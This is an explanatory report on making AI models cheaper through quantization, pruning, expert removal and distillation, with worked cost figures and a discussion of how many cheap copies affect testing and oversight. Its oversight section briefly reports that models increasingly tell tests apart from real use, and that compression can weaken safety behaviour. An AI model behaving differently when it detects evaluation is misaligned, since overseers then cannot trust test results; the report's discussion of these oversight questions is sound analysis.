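# Compressing and distilling large AI models into many cheap copies: what is lost, and what it means for capability and oversight

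## What a copy of a model is and what it costs to run

Compression covers methods that make a trained AI model cheaper to run. A developer can store the model's numbers less precisely, delete some of them, or train a smaller model to imitate the larger one, which is called distillation. Developers do this mostly to save money, or to fit a model onto a phone or a single machine. Compression also allows more copies, because hardware that ran one copy of the original can run several of the compressed version, and sometimes a great many. What those copies can do, and how well anyone can supervise them, depends a good deal on what kind of copies they are.

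### Weights, training and inference

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected processing nodes. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight (or parameter), and the weights determine how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a process in which an algorithm runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. For a language model, the examples are mostly text split into tokens, which are about the size of a short word, and the basic task is to predict the next token. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

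Inference means running the trained network. A user supplies some text, and the computer passes it through the layers to get a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats. This doesn't change the weights, so the product of a training run is a file containing a very long list of numbers and a description of how they connect. Anyone who has the file can run the network as many times as their hardware allows.

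Training a model costs far more than running a copy of it. The Safety Report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* reports that developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips, also called accelerators, that do the arithmetic), while a few dozen are enough to run one. A developer can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on educating one person, because every copy benefits from the same training.

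An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own context, meaning the text it has read and written so far. Two people chatting with the same model at the same time are using two instances, even if one set of weights on one group of accelerators produces both conversations. Engineers often also use "instance" to mean a group of accelerators that serves many users together.

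### The cost of one instance

The standard worked example is Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. It is an old model, but its dimensions are public. Its 70 billion weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) each. Nvidia's H100, a very common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so the model does not fit on one (Singh, 2026, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*). Nvidia's own instructions for developers also give 140 GB, which is too much even for the larger chip they discuss, with 96 GB. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) calculates that the total falls to 35 GB at 4 bits per weight, so one H100 can hold the whole model with 45 GB to spare.

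Running a model requires arithmetic as well as memory. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so each token takes about 2 FLOP (floating-point operations) per weight, or 140 billion FLOP for this model. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16 bits, so it would do the arithmetic for one token in about a seventh of a millisecond.

For every token, the weights first have to move from the chip's memory to its arithmetic units. At the H100's 3.35 TB per second, moving 140 GB takes about 42 milliseconds. Splitting the model across two chips halves both the transfer time and the arithmetic time, so their ratio stays the same. An instance running alone therefore keeps the arithmetic units busy for about 1/295 of the time, which is Singh's figure. Because it spends nearly all of its time moving weights, storing them in fewer bits helps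 a lot. At 4 bits, the transfer takes about 10 milliseconds instead of 42.

Batching attacks the same waste from another side. If a provider processes many users' requests together, the chip reads each weight once and applies it to all of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out the best batch size for the simplest case, a model on one device with short contexts. It is the size at which reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equally long:

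b* = p · C / (2 · B)

Here p is the number of bytes per weight, C is the chip's arithmetic speed in FLOP per second, and B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. For 16-bit weights on an H100, this gives about 295 requests. Up to that point, each extra request lowers the price for everyone without reducing speed. Beyond it, the provider is better off starting a second group of chips.

With 4-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic, b* drops to about 74. In a perfectly full batch, the arithmetic alone determines the price, so using fewer bits per weight saves no money unless the chip also calculates faster at lower precision. Providers rarely run perfectly full batches, though, because their customers want quick answers and the chips in a group lose time exchanging results. Erdil's full model includes these delays. For Llama 3 70B on H100s rented at $2 an hour, and for customers who value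 speed highly, it gives the following:

| Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Accelerators in the group | Requests in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 13 | 136 | 83 | $0.70 |
| 8 | 70 GB | 7 | 109 | 99 | $0.37 |
| 4 | 35 GB | 4 | 90 | 122 | $0.23 |

These costs are calculated, not taken from actual bills. By this estimate, going from 16 bits to 4 makes a token about three times cheaper, because each accelerator carries roughly twice as many instances (22 instead of 10) and each instance runs about one and a half times as fast. The minimum cost for the 16-bit model, with the arithmetic units fully used, would be about $0.11 per million tokens, so most of the $0.70 pays for time when those units are idle.

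### Memory for context

The figures so far leave out the memory needed for the context. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, the software stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a key-value cache. For Llama 3 70B, this takes 2 × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes, or 327,680 bytes per token (the first 2 is there because each token has both a "key" and a "value"). A context of 4,096 tokens therefore takes about 1.3 GB. With 4-bit weights, the H100 has 45 GB left over, which is enough for about 33 instances with contexts of that length. A context of 128,000 tokens takes 42 GB, so only one instance with a context that long would fit.

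Batching does not reduce the cache reads needed for each token. The requests in a batch share the weights, but each has its own cache, which the chip must read for every new token. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that memory bandwidth limits this work at any batch size. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights. At 100,000 tokens of context, each new token requires 36 GB of cache reads, which alone cost about $6 per million tokens. In a batch of more than seven requests, the chip reads more data from the caches than from the weights.

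Compressing the weights therefore helps most with short exchanges. When an instance works on a task for hours and keeps a long record of what it has done, the weights account for only part of the cost of running it. Engineers can also shrink the cache by storing it in fewer bits or by designing the network differently. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 60 KB of cache per token, compared with 360 KB for Mistral Large 2.

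The cost of a task depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price of each token. Many recent models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that if performance depends on this extra computation, each copy needs more hardware and a developer can serve fewer copies at once. A compressed model that needs three times as many tokens to reach the same answer loses most of the saving shown in the table.

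### Four routes to a cheaper instance

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Pruning removes weights or larger parts of the network, such as whole layers. It saves running time only if the hardware can skip what was removed. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts, called experts. Distillation trains a smaller student model to imitate a larger teacher.

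A mixture of experts differs from the other methods because a developer normally chooses it before training instead of applying it to a finished model. The arithmetic falls to 2 FLOP per *active* weight, meaning per weight that the token uses, but all the experts still have to sit in memory. Batching also removes most of the saving on memory reads, because different tokens use different experts. If each token uses a quarter of the experts, chosen evenly and independently, a single request reads a quarter of them, while a batch of 16 reads about 99 percent, by Erdil's formula.

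A student with 8 billion weights instead of 70 billion needs less memory (16 GB at 16 bits per weight) and about a ninth of the arithmetic per token. The price gap in 2024 was smaller. One provider that Erdil cites charged 20 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 8B and 90 cents for the 70B model. Training the student also takes compute. Epoch AI treats distillation as one of several ways to use more compute in training and less in inference. It suggests that a tenfold increase in training compute can very roughly cut inference compute tenfold at equal performance. That estimate has wide error bars, and the tradeoff holds only over a few orders of magnitude.

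### Identical instances, variants and students

A thousand cheap copies of a model can be a thousand instances of one file. Their weights are identical, and they differ only in the text they are given, the tools they can use and which tokens are randomly sampled. Whatever a tester learns about the weights applies to every copy, but no tester can try every context the copies will encounter.

Copies can also include variants, whose weights differ from the original's because somebody has compressed the model or trained it further. A 4-bit version has almost the same weights as its source, but a tester has to measure how similar its behaviour is.

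A student has new weights, usually in a network of a different size, and resembles its teacher because it was trained to imitate it. But some developers first prune a large model and then use the original to train what remains, so the student starts with some of its teacher's weights.

Suppose a developer discovers that a certain phrasing makes its model give dangerous advice, and retrains the model to stop this. If every copy is an instance on the developer's own servers, replacing one file fixes them all. A customer's 4-bit version keeps the fault until someone compresses the retrained model, and someone should then check that the fix survived the rounding. A student model distilled before the fix may or may not have picked up the fault, but retraining the teacher doesn't change the student. An argument about oversight that holds for instances on the developer's servers can therefore fail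 for distilled students.

### What oversight means

Oversight means testing a model before release, monitoring what its instances do in use, and being able to correct, stop or withdraw it. All of this is imperfect even for a single large model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

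Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends mainly on who holds its weights. Some developers publish them, and anyone who downloads them can then reuse or modify the model (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). The Safety Report notes that nobody can recall such a model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where no one is monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover the harm it could do after malicious further training.

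### The two disputes

The first dispute is about what the cheaper versions lose. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets and found that they mostly preserve factual recall but weaken multi-step reasoning, and that a model can become less safe even if its performance holds up. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for quantization, which changed overall trustworthiness very little. A quantized larger model also did better than small models trained from scratch.

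The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Lin and colleagues scored ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness but not the refusal of harmful requests, which von Rad and colleagues measured. Lin and colleagues' overall score is also an average, so it can hide large changes in individual scores. One 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B scored almost the same overall as the original (63.29 percent, compared with 63.19), but its robustness fell by nearly 8 points and its fairness rose by 13. Whether that counts as "little loss" depends on what the model is used for.

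The second dispute is whether many cheap copies are easier or harder to oversee than a few large models. Some argue that they are easier because identical copies share one file to test and repair, and perhaps because small models are less able to hide what they are doing. Others argue that they are harder because they produce more output than reviewers can read, some variants go untested, and nobody can take back the files.

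## The case that trained networks can be cut down with little loss

Researchers who compress models mostly start from the view that a trained network has more weights and more precision than it needs. Training requires more precision than running the network does, because it changes each weight in many tiny steps that rounding would erase if the weight were stored coarsely. After training, each weight only has to be close enough to its final value that its layer gives nearly the same output. Each output is a sum of thousands of weights multiplied by their inputs, so if rounding pushes some weights up and others down, much of the error cancels. Over 4,096 weights with independent errors of similar size, the total error is about 64 times a single error, not 4,096 times.

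A similar argument applies to the number of weights. Many of a layer's inputs rise and fall together, so the weights that multiply them have overlapping effects. If one weight is removed, small changes to the others can make up for much of its effect.

Anyone can test these claims by compressing a model and measuring how well it still performs. The older papers mostly measure perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. It is roughly the number of tokens the model is effectively choosing between when it predicts the next one.

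### Rounding to a grid

The simplest form of quantization divides each weight by a scale, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that number. With N bits per weight, the scale is

Δ = max|w| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

and the network later uses Δ · round(w/Δ) in place of w. At 4 bits the whole numbers run from −7 to 7. If the largest weight is 0.7, the scale is 0.7/7 = 0.1. A weight of 0.234 becomes 2.34, rounds to 2, and comes back as 0.2. No weight moves by more than 0.05.

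Now suppose that one weight in the same set is 7.0. The scale becomes 1.0, and every weight smaller than 0.5 in magnitude rounds to zero, which includes the 0.234 and most of the others. The usual first remedy is to give each group of, say, 128 weights its own scale, so that an outlier affects only its own group. A 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight, which raises the 4-bit Llama 3 70B from 35 GB to about 36 GB.

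### GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant

Before late 2022, the methods quick enough to be practical for the largest language models stayed accurate only down to about 8 bits. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, got to 3 or 4 bits by choosing rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to its old output on a small sample of text, known as calibration data, rather than keeping each weight close to its old value. In symbols, they look for rounded weights Ŵ that make ‖WX − ŴX‖² small, where W holds the original weights and X the layer's inputs.

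GPTQ rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error. For example, if two weights of 0.234 always receive equal inputs, rounding each to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.2, so their sum is 0.4 instead of 0.468. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.2 and adds the missing 0.034 to the second, which becomes 0.268 and rounds to 0.3. The sum is now 0.5, which reduces the error from 0.068 to 0.032. The method took about four GPU hours on models with 175 billion weights.

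Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, observed that a few weights matter far more than the rest. Plain rounding to 3 bits raised the perplexity of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1 percent of weight channels with the largest inputs at 16 bits brought perplexity back down to 11.39, while keeping the 1 percent with the largest weights lowered it only to 22.37.

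A mixture of 3-bit and 16-bit numbers is awkward for a chip to process, so AWQ instead protects the important channels by multiplying their weights by a factor before rounding and dividing their inputs by the same factor. With a factor of 2, the weight of 0.234 becomes 0.468, rounds to 0.5 and counts as 0.25, an error of 0.016 instead of 0.034. But if an enlarged weight exceeds the largest weight in its group, the scale grows and the other weights are rounded more coarsely. AWQ therefore searches for the best factors, and on OPT-6.7B it also reached 11.39, without any 16-bit weights.

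Both methods leave the activations (the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer) at 16 bits. To do the arithmetic at 8 bits, a chip also needs 8-bit activations, but activations have much more extreme outliers than weights do. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found activation outliers about 100 times larger than most other values. If one scale has to cover all the values, an ordinary channel may get only two or three of the 256 available levels. Quantizing OPT-66B's activations this way cut its average accuracy on four tests from 69.5 to 33.1 percent.

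The outliers do at least stay in the same channels whatever the text is. SmoothQuant divides each channel's activations by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by it, which leaves the product unchanged. The usual factor for channel j is

s_j = √(max|X_j| / max|W_j|)

If a channel's largest activation is 64 and its largest weight is 0.25, dividing the activations by 16 and multiplying the weights by 16 makes both maxima 4. Neither the activations nor the weights are then especially hard to round. The resulting 8-bit models took half the memory of the 16-bit versions and ran up to 1.56 times as fast.

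These results are several years old. Newer methods such as QuaRot and SpinQuant use a rotation to mix the weights before rounding them, then undo the rotation elsewhere in the calculation. A rotation across 128 weights can spread an outlier of 7.0 into contributions of about 0.62 to each, which removes much of the problem. But researchers and developers still use the older GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant so widely that von Rad and colleagues chose them for their 2026 comparison.

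### How far rounding goes

The best recent evidence comes from *Beyond 4 bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study. For each score at 4 and 2 bits, it reports the better result from QuaRot or SpinQuant. The question-answering score averages results on seven tests, mostly multiple choice. The generation score averages results on school mathematics problems and short programming tasks, where the model must write out an answer.

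| Model | Score (%) | 16 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits with a codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Question answering | 71.0 | 69.3 | 29.3 | 63.3 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Generation | 73.2 | 65.8 | 0.0 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Question answering | 73.1 | 71.8 | 29.0 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Generation | 42.9 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Question answering | 72.6 | 70.3 | 29.4 | 66.0 |
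| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Generation | 61.8 | 66.2 | 0.0 | 54.0 |

Sukthanker and colleagues call 4 bits "near-lossless". This is fair for question answering, where the models lost between 1.3 and 2.3 points, but less fair for generation, where the two dense models (which use all their weights for every token) lost about a tenth of their scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, scored higher on generation at 4 bits than at 16, which the researchers treat as no loss rather than a real gain. Von Rad and colleagues found much the same with GPTQ and AWQ, which kept about 99 percent or more of the original scores on knowledge tests but often less on reasoning.

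With plain rounding to 2 bits, question-answering scores fall to the level of guessing and generation scores fall to zero. Sukthanker and colleagues attribute this to the grid rather than the number of bits. A 2-bit grid rounds each weight to one of four levels. A codebook can instead replace each group of eight weights with the closest of 65,536 learned patterns. Identifying a pattern takes 16 bits, which is still 2 bits per weight, but the patterns can be fitted to the combinations of values that the weights tend to take. On the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, after rotation, the best possible 2-bit grid left a relative squared error of 0.118, compared with 0.080 for an eight-weight codebook.

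Calibration data also matters a great deal at 2 bits. Calibrating on reasoning problems instead of web text raised Phi-4-mini's generation score from 12.2 to 37.4, and Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 61.8, its full 16-bit score. Not every mixture-of-experts model recovers this well. OLMoE, a smaller one, kept only about 64 percent of its 16-bit score.

Compressing a model to 2 bits per weight is of doubtful value, even with a codebook. The study estimates that the weights take up 2.0 GB for Llama 3.1 8B at 2 bits and 1.9 GB for Phi-4-mini at 4 bits. The 4-bit Phi scores slightly better on question answering and much better on generation. Different companies trained the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bit width, but a developer with 2 GB to spare would have little reason to choose the 2-bit Llama.

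Low precision can also make a model write more, which offsets part of the savings. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the 2-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B got stuck repeating itself more often than the 16-bit version, and its accuracy was 40.5 percent, compared with 72.1. A setting that discourages repetition raised the 2-bit version's accuracy to 63.4 percent and the 16-bit version's to 77.1. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) claims that low-bit models also write longer reasoning.

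### Training at low precision

The methods so far all round the weights of a finished model. Quantization-aware training includes the rounding in training itself. The network makes its predictions with rounded weights, and the training algorithm adjusts an unrounded copy of them. The slope of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide these adjustments. Developers work around this by treating the slope as 1.

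Rounding the weights after training is meant to keep each layer close to the original. Training at low precision instead adjusts the weights to improve the rounded network's performance, even if its internal calculations end up far from those of the original model. It can therefore produce a usable model when rounding afterwards would not, but testers have less reason to assume that the result behaves like the original.

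Training a model at low precision can recover much of the accuracy lost when its weights are rounded after training. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. At 2 bits, the model scored 4.8 percent when rounded after training with GPTQ and 78.3 percent when trained at low precision. At 3 bits, where rounding after training already seriously damages reasoning, the version trained at low precision still averaged about 8 points below the 16-bit model.

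It also takes more computing resources. Sukthanker and colleagues estimate that full training of this kind needs 112 GB of memory for Llama 3.1 8B, not counting temporary storage, while the finished 2-bit weights take up 2 GB. A less demanding compromise is to round first, then briefly train only the codebook to imitate the original model. This raised Llama's question-answering score to 67.4, still nearly 6 points short.

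The case that models can be compressed with little loss and no retraining holds down to about 4 bits. Below that, keeping the loss small depends on codebooks, extra training or both.

### What it costs to remove a weight

A simple way to prune a network is to delete its smallest weights. But a small weight on a large input may matter more than a large weight on a small one, and this rule doesn't account for how other weights could compensate for the deletion. Hassibi and colleagues addressed both problems in 1993 with a pruning method called Optimal Brain Surgeon.

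Let δ be the changes to all the weights. At the end of training the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is near a minimum, where its slope is about zero. A small change therefore raises it by approximately

ΔL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, records how sharply the loss curves as each pair of weights changes. Removing weight m means that δ_m = −w_m. The other changes are free, and the best ones are those that make ΔL smallest. Minimising with a Lagrange multiplier λ gives Hδ = −λe_m, where e_m has a 1 in position m and zeros elsewhere, so δ = −λH⁻¹e_m. The m-th entry has to equal −w_m, which means that λ = w_m / [H⁻¹]_mm. Putting this back in gives the correction and the cost:

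δ = −(w_m / [H⁻¹]_mm) · H⁻¹e_m

ΔL = w_m² / (2[H⁻¹]_mm)

Suppose two weights of 0.5 and 0.3 have inputs of equal strength with a correlation of 0.8. H then has 1s on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, and [H⁻¹]₁₁ is 2.78. Deleting the first weight without adjusting the second raises the error by ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. With the correction, the second weight rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and the error increases by only 0.045. The increase is nearly two thirds smaller because the larger second weight makes up for much of the first weight's contribution.

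The method can't be used directly on a large language model, because H has as many rows and columns as the model has weights. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) makes it workable by treating each layer separately and measuring only the change in that layer's output. H then depends only on the layer's inputs, and the formula is exact. (The paper omits the factor of 2 because it defines the loss as the full squared error.) Each row of the weight matrix would still need its own inverse of H, because each row loses different weights. SparseGPT avoids this by processing all rows from left to right and correcting only the weights further to the right, so all rows can use the same sequence of inverses.

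GPTQ uses the same mathematics, with the rounding error in place of w_m. Pruning is the special case where the weight rounds to zero.

SparseGPT set 50 to 60 percent of OPT-175B's weights to zero with little loss, in under four and a half hours on one GPU. Deleting the smallest weights worked only up to about 10 percent and ruined the model beyond 30 percent. Frantar and Alistarh also found that larger models lose less when the same share of weights is removed, which fits the view that a larger share of their weights is redundant.

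### Wanda

Wanda, which Sun and colleagues presented in 2024, is faster still. It scores each weight by its absolute value times the size (norm) of its input over the calibration text, |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖, and deletes the lowest-scoring weights without adjusting the rest. Suppose one weight is 0.5 with an input norm of 0.1, and another is 0.2 with an input norm of 2. Pruning by weight size alone would delete the 0.2. Wanda scores them 0.05 and 0.4, so it deletes the 0.5, which contributes an eighth as much to the output.

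Wanda's score follows from the Surgeon's formula if the inputs are uncorrelated. H is then diagonal, with entries ‖X_j‖², and removing a weight w adds an error of ½w²‖X_j‖², half the square of Wanda's score, so both methods rank the weights identically. The remaining weights need no adjustment because they can't compensate for the one removed. Real inputs are correlated, so Wanda gives up some accuracy for speed. Von Rad and colleagues needed 41 seconds to prune Llama 3.1 8B with Wanda and just over four minutes with SparseGPT.

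*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) compared ways of choosing which half of a model's weights to remove. With the Wanda method, Mistral 7B's perplexity rose only from 4.37 to 4.52, although the model also gave stereotyped answers much more often. Removing the smallest weights instead raised perplexity to 6.29, and removing weights at random raised it to 97,849. Half the weights can therefore be removed with little effect on Mistral's perplexity, but only if they are chosen well. Two other models did worse with Wanda at 50 percent, and Gemma 2 9B's perplexity rose from 8.94 to 13.10, then to 67.71 at 70 percent.

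Removing half the weights is too much for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, judging by their test scores. When von Rad and colleagues did this to Llama 3.1 8B, it kept 84 to 86 percent of its score on knowledge tests, depending on the method. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 90 to 93 percent. Storing the same models in 4 bits saves more memory and lowers scores by about 1 percent. The 2023 result for OPT-175B may be right about very large models, but it was measured by perplexity, which understates the loss.

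### When zeros save anything

SparseGPT and Wanda, in their basic form, do unstructured pruning, so the zeros can fall anywhere. A zero stored as a 16-bit number still takes 16 bits, and an ordinary chip fetches it from memory and multiplies by it like any other number. Rath and Maliakkal found that on Apple hardware, Mistral 7B took up 14.5 GB both before and after pruning and ran no faster.

The 2:4 pattern is a compromise that requires two of every four neighbouring weights to be zero. Some Nvidia chips, starting with the Ampere generation, have circuits that skip zeros arranged this way. Von Rad and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 8B at 41,500 tokens per second in its original form, about 42,000 with unstructured zeros, and about 71,000 with the 2:4 pattern. Their 2:4 models used no less memory, though, because the software still stored the zeros.

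The restriction reduces accuracy because sometimes three of the four weights matter. With Wanda, Llama's retention on knowledge tests fell from 84 percent with free placement to 61 percent with 2:4.

Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns, attention heads (parallel units that relate tokens to one another) or layers. This leaves a smaller ordinary network, which runs faster and takes less memory on any hardware. But structured pruning also does the most damage at a given size, because every unit removed contains some useful weights. Developers therefore usually retrain the remaining network with the original model as a teacher.

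Quantization also has a hardware problem, though a milder one. In the same tests, AWQ cut the model from 15.0 to 5.4 GB and response time by about 30 percent, but total output under heavy load fell slightly, to 38,000 tokens per second. AWQ still does its arithmetic at 16 bits, and the speed of that arithmetic limits output when the batch is full. SmoothQuant, which does its arithmetic at 8 bits, reached 55,000 tokens per second.

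### Removing whole experts

A mixture of experts is a kind of structured pruning that does much less damage. In each layer, a small component called the router scores the experts for the current token, sends the token to the highest-scoring few and adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, has 1,026 billion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. It therefore needs about 64 billion FLOP per token, less than half of what Llama 3 70B needs. But memory still has to hold all 384 experts in every layer, so the model takes up about 513 GB even at 4 bits per weight.

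Removing half the experts frees nearly half of that memory, so more copies fit on the same hardware. The arithmetic per token stays the same, because the router still picks eight experts for each token from those that remain.

The hard part is deciding which experts to remove. An obvious choice is the ones the router picks least often, but a rarely used expert may be a specialist that matters whenever it is in use. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, instead take the average, over only the tokens that an expert handles, of its router score times the size of its output. Like Wanda's score, this estimates how much would go missing. They tested it on two very large models and removed half the experts without any retraining:

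| Test (% correct) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Half removed | Kimi-K2 | Half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 63.6 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 62.4 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 54.0 | 52.2 | 55.4 | 57.6 |
| Using tools over several turns | 38.0 | 37.1 | 35.5 | 16.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 75.0 | 69.2 | 78.0 | 64.3 |

For programming, this is the most impressive result in favour of compression. The final model writes code almost as well as the 4-bit Kimi-K2 it was made from, and needs roughly an eighth of the memory of a 16-bit original. The table doesn't include any loss from the earlier reduction to 4 bits. When the researchers removed the least-used half instead, both models scored zero on fixing software.

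The last two rows are a problem for the general claim. Kimi-K2 lost more than half its score on multi-turn tool use and nearly 14 points on multiple choice. Lasby and colleagues had chosen which experts to keep using calibration data that included a lot of programming. When they used general web text instead, performance on code collapsed, and some of the models produced nothing coherent. Half the experts could be removed with little loss on one kind of task, but they were needed for others. Removing only a quarter was much safer. Multiple-choice scores fell by less than a point in both models, although Kimi-K2 still dropped from 35.5 to 26.3 on the tool-use test.

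Similar experts can also be merged instead of removed, so that something of each survives. Lasby and colleagues argue that merging unavoidably introduces error when the router has learned to blend two experts differently for different tokens, because a merged expert fixes the blend. The error grows with how much the blend varies and how different the two experts are. In their tests, merging worked well on multiple-choice questions but badly on longer written answers. *DPMA* (2026) combines removing experts, merging them, and absorbing removed experts into those that stay. It reports a modest gain over removal alone on OLMoE, from 45.7 to between 47.4 and 48.0 percent. The two papers' results don't really conflict, because *DPMA* used multiple-choice tests.

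The number of experts a model can lose with little harm probably also depends on how many it has. Mixtral 8x7B has only eight per layer. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) removed experts from it in five stages and found that its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell in nearly a straight line, starting with the first stage.

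## The case that a small student can replace its teacher

Distillation is a bolder approach than quantization or pruning, which keep most of the large network. It trains a much smaller network, with its own weights, to behave like the large one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. Hinton and his colleagues thought researchers had neglected the approach because they tended to equate a network's knowledge with the values of its weights. In their view, the knowledge is the mapping from inputs to outputs, and a network of a different size can learn the same mapping.

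### Soft targets

In ordinary training, a network is given only the right answer to each example. Once trained, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good network will very rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. A student that learns to match these probabilities, called soft targets, learns which things resemble each other as well as which answer is right.

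Unfortunately, a confident teacher gives wrong answers such small probabilities that they barely affect the student's training. The remedy is to flatten the probabilities first. A network's last layer produces a score, or logit, z_i for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities with

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Logits of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01 at temperature 1, and 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12 at temperature 3. The ranking is the same, but at the higher temperature the student has much more reason to learn that the second answer is better than the third.

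The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and goes back to temperature 1 afterwards. If the right answers are known, the loss has two parts:

L = λ · T² · (−Σ p_i log q_i) + (1 − λ) · (−log q_c)

Here p_i and q_i are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, and q_c is the student's probability for the correct answer at temperature 1. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with much less weight on the second part. The factor T² is there because the gradients of the first part, which determine how training adjusts the student, shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T².

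Suppose the student's logits are 5, 1 and 1, so that it picks the right answer but scores the two wrong ones equally. Leaving λ aside, the first part of the loss pushes each logit with a strength of T · (q_i − p_i). For the third answer, this strength is 0.011 at temperature 1 and 0.15 at temperature 3, about 14 times as much.

Hinton and colleagues first tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A network with about half as many weights made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the ordinary version lacked the large network's protections against memorising its training examples. The researchers then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The student still recognised 98.6 percent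 of the 3s in the test, after they raised its built-in preference for answering "3" by an amount chosen to suit the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. In a similar way, a student can pick up traits that nobody meant to teach it.

They also distilled ten speech-recognition networks into one network the same size as each of the ten. It classified 60.8 percent of short sound segments correctly, compared with 61.1 percent for the ten together and 58.9 percent for a single network with ordinary training. The distilled network kept most of the improvement from combining ten networks and needed a tenth of the computation to run.

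### Training on the teacher's text

At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens. A developer who has the teacher's weights can run both models over the same text and apply the soft-target loss at each position, so the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities every time. The two models normally have to share a vocabulary.

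The simpler method uses only the teacher's written answers. The teacher answers a large set of prompts, and the student trains on the answers as ordinary text. Each token is a sample from the teacher's probabilities, so the student can learn those probabilities from enough samples. With the probabilities above, however, the second token appears only about once in 20 samples and the third about once in 150. The method doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, so outsiders can use it on a company's model without permission.

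With either method, the student trains on text it did not write, but in use it has to continue its own text. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, point out that an early error can affect every later prediction, because each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose a student has a 1 in 1,000 chance per token of writing something its teacher never would. The chance of at least one such error is about 10 percent over 100 tokens and more than 99 percent over 5,000 tokens, a length that is not unusual for a reasoning model. After the first error, the student is continuing a kind of text it never saw in training, so further errors become more likely.

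### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation deals with this by training the student on its own answers. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher calculates in a single pass the probability it would have given each token. Training makes the student more likely to write tokens to which the teacher gives high probability and less likely to write the others. The updated student then answers new prompts.

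*On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a version in which each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the score is −3.0. If the teacher gives it 0.7, the score is +0.15.

In one of its examples, the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, when the answer was zero because the ice cubes melt. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began each wrong line of thought, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, would have given the whole answer a single score, without showing where the reasoning went wrong.

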